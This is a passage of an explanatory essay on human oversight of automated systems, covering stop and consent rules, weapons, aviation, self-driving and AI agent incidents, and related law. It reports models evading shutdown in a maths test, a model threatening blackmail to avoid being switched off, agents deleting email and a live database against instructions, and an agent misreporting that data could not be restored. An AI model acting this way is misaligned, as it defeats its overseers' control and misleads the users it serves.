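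Others may object that five seconds is too short, and it is for anyone who needs 11. The group concedes much of this. It accepts that less than ten seconds wasn't enough for the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in the 2003 Iraq war. It defends five seconds as a minimum that commanders could raise, and says that operators also need training and better displays.

How much it matters that five seconds is short depends on what the weapon does if nobody responds, and the proposal isn't entirely clear about this. The group wants human authorisation to be the normal case, which suggests a consent rule, where the weapon acts only if a human approves. But it also describes the five seconds as a chance to intervene, which suggests an exception rule, where the weapon acts unless a human stops it. The short time is a serious problem only under an exception rule, because under a consent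 rule the five-second minimum just prevents hasty approval.

Burak Oktenli, writing in a personal capacity for the Modern War Institute at West Point, instead proposes a system that would pause before a high-stakes action and abort if it did not receive authority to proceed within a limited time. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, so that an enemy who deceived the model still couldn't release the weapon. The time limit given for his system in the table, also five seconds, is an assumption.

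| What happens | Five-second minimum with an exception rule | Five-second minimum with a consent rule | Hold, then abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator approves after two seconds | Fires after five | Fires after five | Fires after two |
| She refuses after four seconds | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| She is still reading after five seconds | Fires | Keeps waiting | Aborts |
| The enemy jams the link | Fires | Keeps waiting | Aborts |

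Oktenli's design protects people better if the operator is slow or out of reach, but it doesn't prevent careless approval. It also lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming the link, and the ability to work despite jamming is one of the main military reasons for making weapons autonomous. A force could combine the two proposals by requiring a minimum time before any approval takes effect and aborting the action if no approval arrives.

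He opposes slowing autonomous systems to human speed because the enemy won't do the same. But he would require a person to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure, and the system would have to wait as long as that person needs. It could reposition itself or collect more data without authorisation. The two proposals are therefore closer than they seem from the argument about speed. Neither includes a test of whether operators would decide any better.

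### Stopping halfway

Stopping an action that has begun can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the file agent moves a project to the archive by first changing the office's index, then copying the files and then deleting the originals. If the manager stops it after the first step, the index will point to an empty folder. If the agent instead copies the files, checks the copies, changes the index and then deletes the originals, the manager can stop it at any point and staff will still find their files.

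Databases avoid half-finished work by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an interruption before the end cancels the whole group. But a database can cancel only its own changes, not a payment or an email that an agent has already sent. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed breaking long jobs into steps, each paired with a second step that makes up for it if the job fails, as a refund makes up for a payment. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so a careful designer leaves them until last.

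The stop also has to reach everything that is running. By the time the manager presses the button, the agent may have handed folders to three other agents and scheduled another job for midnight. Software in data centres often restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, so an agent she shuts down may be back within seconds. Having the storage provider refuse all further deletions is usually more reliable, because it works however many copies of the agent exist. That would protect the files but wouldn't stop the agents from sending emails.

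### Systems that learn from being stopped

A system that learns from experience may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person stops it and carries it back in.

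Suppose a robot earns 10 for a trip outside to fetch something and 6 for a session of sorting indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person interrupts the trip, which then earns nothing. A robot that averages its results will value going outside at 5 and learn to stay indoors. The person wanted only to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed which job it prefers. In another setting, a robot could learn in the same way to avoid the person or block the stop button.

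Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. Some learning methods nearly have this property. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, whatever the agent actually does next. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching a box from outside, but a person often carries it back in when it rains. With Q-learning, the robot learns the reward on dry days and values going outside at 10 despite the interruptions. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so the robot values going outside at only 5. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa removes this bias.

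Their guarantees hold only in the long run, and for Q-learning and Sarsa only in simple environments that the agent can explore repeatedly. The agent must also run uninterrupted often enough to learn what happens when nobody stops it. A robot that people stopped on every trip would never learn that fetching boxes earns 10. The proofs therefore allow some stop commands to fail early in training, as long as failures become rarer over time. Such failures may be acceptable for a warehouse robot in a simulator, but not for a weapon.

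Safe interruptibility removes only the bias that interruptions introduce into learning. An agent may have other reasons to resist, for example if it works out from a document that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. And an agent that learns nothing from a stop will repeat its mistakes. If a manager halts the deletion of some contracts, a safely interruptible agent may try to delete them again next week. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the system treats her refusal as evidence of what she wants. A firm would probably want to combine the two approaches, so that the agent learns which files to leave alone but doesn't learn to avoid the manager.

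### Tests of whether language models accept shutdown

Orseau and Armstrong's results can't predict how language models will behave, because these models learn partly from human writing, which includes a great deal about machines being switched off. Researchers have tested some models directly. In the maths test that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models usually found a way to carry on. In another experiment, a model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to switch it off, and it threatened to reveal his affair.

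Researchers disagree about what this resistance to shutdown means. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that it can arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove. A team at Google DeepMind found that it disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown. The models may therefore have been trying to finish their assigned task and misjudging which instruction took priority. Thorstad adds that continuing did no harm in the maths test, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. Newer models have been released since that test.

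For someone who needs to stop an agent, whether the stop works matters more than the agent's motive. A manager who has just noticed an agent deleting the wrong files may not word her instruction carefully or explain her reasons. If she can only ask the agent to stop, she depends on how it interprets her message. Having the storage provider withdraw the agent's access would stop the deletions regardless.

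## How have these arrangements failed in practice?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried and failed to stop an agent by messaging it. She had connected OpenClaw, the agent the Virginia Tech students used, to her email. By her own account on X, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk. She messaged it from her phone to stop, then again in capitals, but it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and stop it there. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

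Yue thinks this happened because the agent lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out the instruction. She published screenshots but not a full log, so this remains her own diagnosis. The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had broken it, but a model's account of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

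Her consent rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The agent had permission to delete email, and no software checked for her approval before a deletion went through. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted any email even if it had lost that sentence. Her orders to stop had the same weakness, because they went to the same model through the same chat.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Jason Lemkin, the software investor using it, had told it to change nothing during a freeze. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

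The evidence in both cases comes mainly from the users' own posts. Official investigators have examined some older failures much more thoroughly.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their system sent the aircraft a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

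The crew had a minute, much longer than the 11 seconds in the last section's time budget, but few ways to check what the aircraft was. Their communications equipment hadn't arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They hadn't loaded the codes for a second form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display, so its pilot and navigator had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. The Patriot's computer also defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover types from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted the definition.

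The Patriot crew could have held their fire, and the British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, and the army had trained them to react fast and trust the system. Their decision to fire showed automation bias, which this training encouraged. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, adds that tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this.

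Eleven days after the Tornado, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Hawley, the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without a separate order to fire. On this account, the people who took the launchers off standby thought they were only preparing to fire, but standby was the only thing preventing a launch.

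The Patriot shot down the Tornado after a human approved the shot, and the F/A-18 apparently without human approval. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". It thought this suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. That might have saved the F/A-18, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision. An army inquiry that Hawley quotes concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

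### One silent second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do immediately by steering or braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez.

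| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, with no alert | Looked down |
| About 1 | Continued to suppress braking | Looked up |
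| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently | Looked ahead |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Steered left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road.

Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could check whether the danger was real, and Uber relied on the operator to take over. But the car gave no alert when the pause began, so she could know it had started only if she had seen the danger herself. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded its alert and began to slow gently.

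Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began, and it covered almost 19 of them before the pause ended. Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her, because Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, and it would still have hit her, at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39.

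Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. In simulations of 20 versions of Herzberg's path, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, but independent track tests also favoured the system. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which command should take priority.

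The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

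### The override that lasted five seconds

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX also had an override, but its effect was temporary. Software they didn't know about, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It was meant to act when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down during a normal climb.

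A pilot could stop MCAS with the control-wheel switch that adjusts the tail, but five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still read high. Whether the system can resume by itself, the last of the six items in an override condition, mattered most here. Pulling back on the control column, which stops automatic tail movements on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS. To keep it off, pilots had to use a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the tail's electric motor, then move the tail with a hand wheel.

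On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, encountered this fault on a flight to Jakarta. They used the cutout switches and landed safely, but their entry in the maintenance log didn't mention the switches. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to his copilot, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft dived into the sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

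Neither Lion Air crew had read about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the cutout switches if the nose moved down by itself.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cutout switches to stop MCAS, the automatic system pushing the nose down, on 10 March 2019, but their aircraft still crashed. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, the captain partly corrected it, and MCAS began again. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the copilot called for the cutout switches. The next MCAS command had no effect, but the pilots couldn't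 turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. They had left the engines at take-off power, and at high speed the air pressed hard on the tail.

More than two minutes later, the pilots apparently switched the motor back on, presumably because they had no other way to raise the nose. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground within half a minute. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would begin to correct such a movement within about four seconds. This allowed little extra time for a crew dealing with several warnings at once. On the Ethiopian flight, a false stall warning was shaking the captain's control column while his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the copilot's. Business Jet Traveler lists the faulty assumptions about response times among the failings that a congressional investigation identified.

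### If one answer had been different

The five questions from the first section give a row-by-row comparison. The Patriot column covers the Tornado, for which the official account is fuller.

| Question | Patriot | Tempe | 737 MAX | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who initiates the action? | The computer identifies a threat, and the crew launches | The software chooses each movement on a route that Uber set | MCAS, on one sensor's reading | Yue asks for suggestions, and the agent starts deleting |
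| Does it need a yes? | Yes | No, the car continues unless the operator takes over | No | Yes, but only in words |
| Who can override it? | The crew, by holding fire | The operator, by steering or braking | The pilots, for five seconds or by cutting off the motor | Yue, at the computer |
| What does the operator know? | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | What she can see, with an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | On Lion Air, nothing about MCAS | What the agent is doing, from its messages |
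| Can anyone delay or interrupt it? | About a minute to hold fire, nothing after launch | Two to four seconds if attentive | Yes, but MCAS can restart | Not from her phone |

An override existed on paper in every case. To find out whether it mattered who started, confirmed, overrode or stopped an action, we can change one of these roles at a time and ask whether the outcome would have been different.

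If Yue's mailbox had blocked deletions until she approved them, that alone would have protected her messages, even though the agent forgot her instruction and she was away from her computer. The failure of the consent rule was enough to cause the loss, and the missing interrupt only affected how many messages were deleted.

The attack on the Tornado depended on several failures happening together. The British inquiry concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented it, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. A better link to headquarters would have made the missile crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. The rule requiring the crew's consent was in force throughout, but the information on their screen gave them a reason to consent.

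In Tempe, the operator's inattention and the software's failure to brake were fatal only in combination. An attentive operator would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, and so would Volvo's braking system, even with the operator looking at her phone. An alert at the start of the second in which the software held off braking without warning her would have helped much less, because 1.2 seconds before impact she would hardly have had time to look up, understand and brake.

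On the MAX, comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, since MCAS could have stayed off when they disagreed. Boeing later redesigned it this way. Giving pilots more information was a less reliable remedy, because knowing about an override helps only if it still works when they use it. The first Lion Air crew to face the fault survived without having heard of MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew died after receiving the new instructions.

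These comparisons are partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun the events. They also can't show how often any arrangement fails, since all four cases were chosen because something went wrong. More cases chosen the same way would still leave out the times when the arrangement worked. Even the Lion Air flight on which the crew coped became well known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

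Even an official percentage can mislead. Hawley reports that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against the roughly 41,000 coalition flights, the rate is about one in 20,000. The first figure measures how reliable decisions to fire were, while the second is closer to the risk a pilot faced, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. In Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but the braking software's failure rate can't be calculated from that number, because operators were there to step in before the software was needed.

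After the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would probably have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened about three months after the analysis.

### Who took the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight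 447, which crashed in 2009.

After the Tempe crash, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, and the company settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She was the only person convicted, although she had not designed the system's one-second braking delay, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking or removed the second employee from the car.

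Elish's idea applies to people with little control, but Vasquez had more control than that. She had two to four seconds to respond, and would have had the road in view during that time if she hadn't been looking at her phone. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, although she had longer than that.

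The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also described long spells of distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, which makes Uber's failure to prevent them harder to excuse. The case supports Elish's argument about the uneven legal consequences, but not the idea that the operator was powerless.

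The Patriot crew had about a minute to refuse, yet the official accounts mostly placed the blame elsewhere. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, and traces their mistakes to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, but spreading responsibility over so many people and years may mean that nobody in particular is answerable to the dead men's families.

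Blame for the MAX shifted over time. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots, who were dead and couldn't reply, had in some cases not completely followed the procedures. This closely fits Elish's pattern. In 2020 Democratic staff in Congress published the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, and Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

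In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted the only employee to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot, and a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025. The crews' role is still disputed. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, American and French investigators objected that it included too little about how the pilots had handled the aircraft.

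Yue blamed herself and called it a rookie mistake. She had very little control once the deletions began, but she had chosen to give the agent access to her real inbox. Vasquez had no comparable say over Uber's software, and the Lion Air pilots could hardly have prepared for software that Boeing hadn't told them about. Judging whether the wrong person was blamed therefore requires looking at who could have changed the arrangement earlier, as well as who was at the controls.

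## What do laws and standards require?

Arizona hardly regulated tests of self-driving cars, so Uber decided for itself when its cars in Tempe would alert the operator and how many employees would ride in them. Several other kinds of automated action now have their own rules, but each set covers part of a delegation architecture and leaves the rest to the designer.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The Act excludes military systems. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the design must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

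- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

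These duties cover information and overriding in detail but include very little about consent. A hiring system that rejects applicants automatically could in principle comply with Article 14 if a recruiter can understand it, reverse its rejections and stop it. The Act also sets no minimum time for doing any of this. Awareness of automation bias may offer little protection, judging by the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

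One use that does require explicit confirmation is identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the main uses.

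If each of the two reviewers catches half of the false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 75 per cent, because a false match gets through only when both miss it. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's answer, they catch 50 per cent. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications. Such a log would show two approvals but not whether the second person had looked at the faces.

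None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

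### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to a consent rule. It forbids organisations from using automated processing alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

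Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision as a formality. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's doctors did, would presumably not meet this standard.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

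The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, while the agency, which did know, would not have to give her one.

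In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and the agency had much of the real authority. Unusually, the judgment attaches legal duties to the real authority. It doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and neither a high rate of agreement with the scores nor a high approval rate proves much.

The rights that follow mostly help the applicant rather than the reviewer. In a 2025 case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. Article 22 doesn't suspend a decision during review, so an applicant may win her challenge after someone else has bought the flat she wanted.

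### Automated limits on automated trading

Nobody could approve every order that a trading program sends to a stock exchange, so the US market-access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, relies on automated checks. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange directly or let customers trade through them. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash that May, and adopted it in November.

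The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Only people the broker has authorised may use its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The checks must generally be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so that customers can't switch them off. The broker must review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

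Knight Capital was the first firm to pay a penalty under the rule. On 1 August 2012 a faulty update reactivated old code on one of its servers. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars. According to the SEC's 2013 order, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

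Knight's senior employees saw unwanted shares piling up after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from because the account combined positions from several sources. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it, and no firm-wide capital limit blocked further orders from that account. A preset limit would have worked without anyone first finding the cause. In one attempt at a repair, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

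The rule nevertheless doesn't expressly require a stop button. By contrast, EU rules for algorithmic trading require investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders.

### Standards on control and identity

ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, gives engineers more detail than a requirement for a stop button. It covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another external agent can intervene in an AI system's functioning. A designer following it would work out which internal states an operator can observe, how control passes from one party to the other, what resources the transfer uses, and what happens if the system's condition is uncertain during the transfer.

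The specification describes an interrupt better than any of the laws do. For the file agent, it would mean establishing whether the agent is scanning, copying or deleting when the office manager presses stop, and who controls the files until the agent has stopped. But the specification is voluntary, and because it covers every kind of AI system, it can't set one time limit for all of them.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. It proposes a project on how organisations could identify their agents, limit what each may do, link an agent's actions to the person it acts for, and keep reliable logs. It also raises the question of how to tie a human approval to a particular agent's request.

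The coordinator, the sorter and the archiver raise these problems, and all three might log in as the office manager. A concept paper collects comments and imposes no duties. Any guidance that follows will also be voluntary.

### Who selects a weapon's target?

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Its main categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

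A missile that steers itself for an hour towards a ship that an officer chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while a gun that picks its own targets is autonomous even if an officer watches throughout and can abort every attack. The directive calls such a gun operator-supervised, and the supervisor must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The meaning of "selecting a target" is less clear. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) considers an operator who tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles matching certain parameters. The operator chooses the category, and the weapon finds the individual vehicle. If selection includes both steps, the operator and the weapon share it. If it includes only the second, the weapon does all of it, but the definition ignores the operator's contribution. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*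 (Anews, 2026), the operator may as a result not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Sari treats software that recommends targets as separate from autonomous weapons because it informs a decision and doesn't apply force itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a missile could still be classed as semi-autonomous even if an operator merely forwarded the software's target list to it.

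The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how much judgement, whose, when, or about what. US officials told the UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The directive requires senior officials to review most proposed autonomous weapons, but exempts some defensive systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version didn't radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

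The directive is more definite about limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. This rule sets the default for when the operator is silent, and it resembles the hold that Oktenli proposed.

### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have been published by late November, but one could exist, because the Pentagon doesn't publish all its policies. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing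 it.

That doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and envisages a move to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine's chapter is about the future. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

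The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, and Anthropic sued after the government moved against it. On overrides, the memorandum favours the chain of command over the vendor, but doesn't specify where in that chain someone must decide.

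Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to include safeguards in the 2027 defence bill.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but the treaty has no protocol specifically on them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

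The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts had already agreed on elements of such an instrument, but not on its legal nature. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

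Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel are among those that oppose the proposed approach. The talks take place under a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in October 163 states had voted in one of its committees to back a call for negotiations. A majority there can start a treaty process outside the current treaty, but it can't bind countries that stay out.

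The definition in the experts' draft from June also depends on who selects the target. As Sari quotes it, a lethal autonomous weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". Because the draft joins the three functions with "and", a weapon could fall outside the definition if a person performed just one of them. This is one reason the countries have argued so long over what each word covers.

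### Should people decide earlier?

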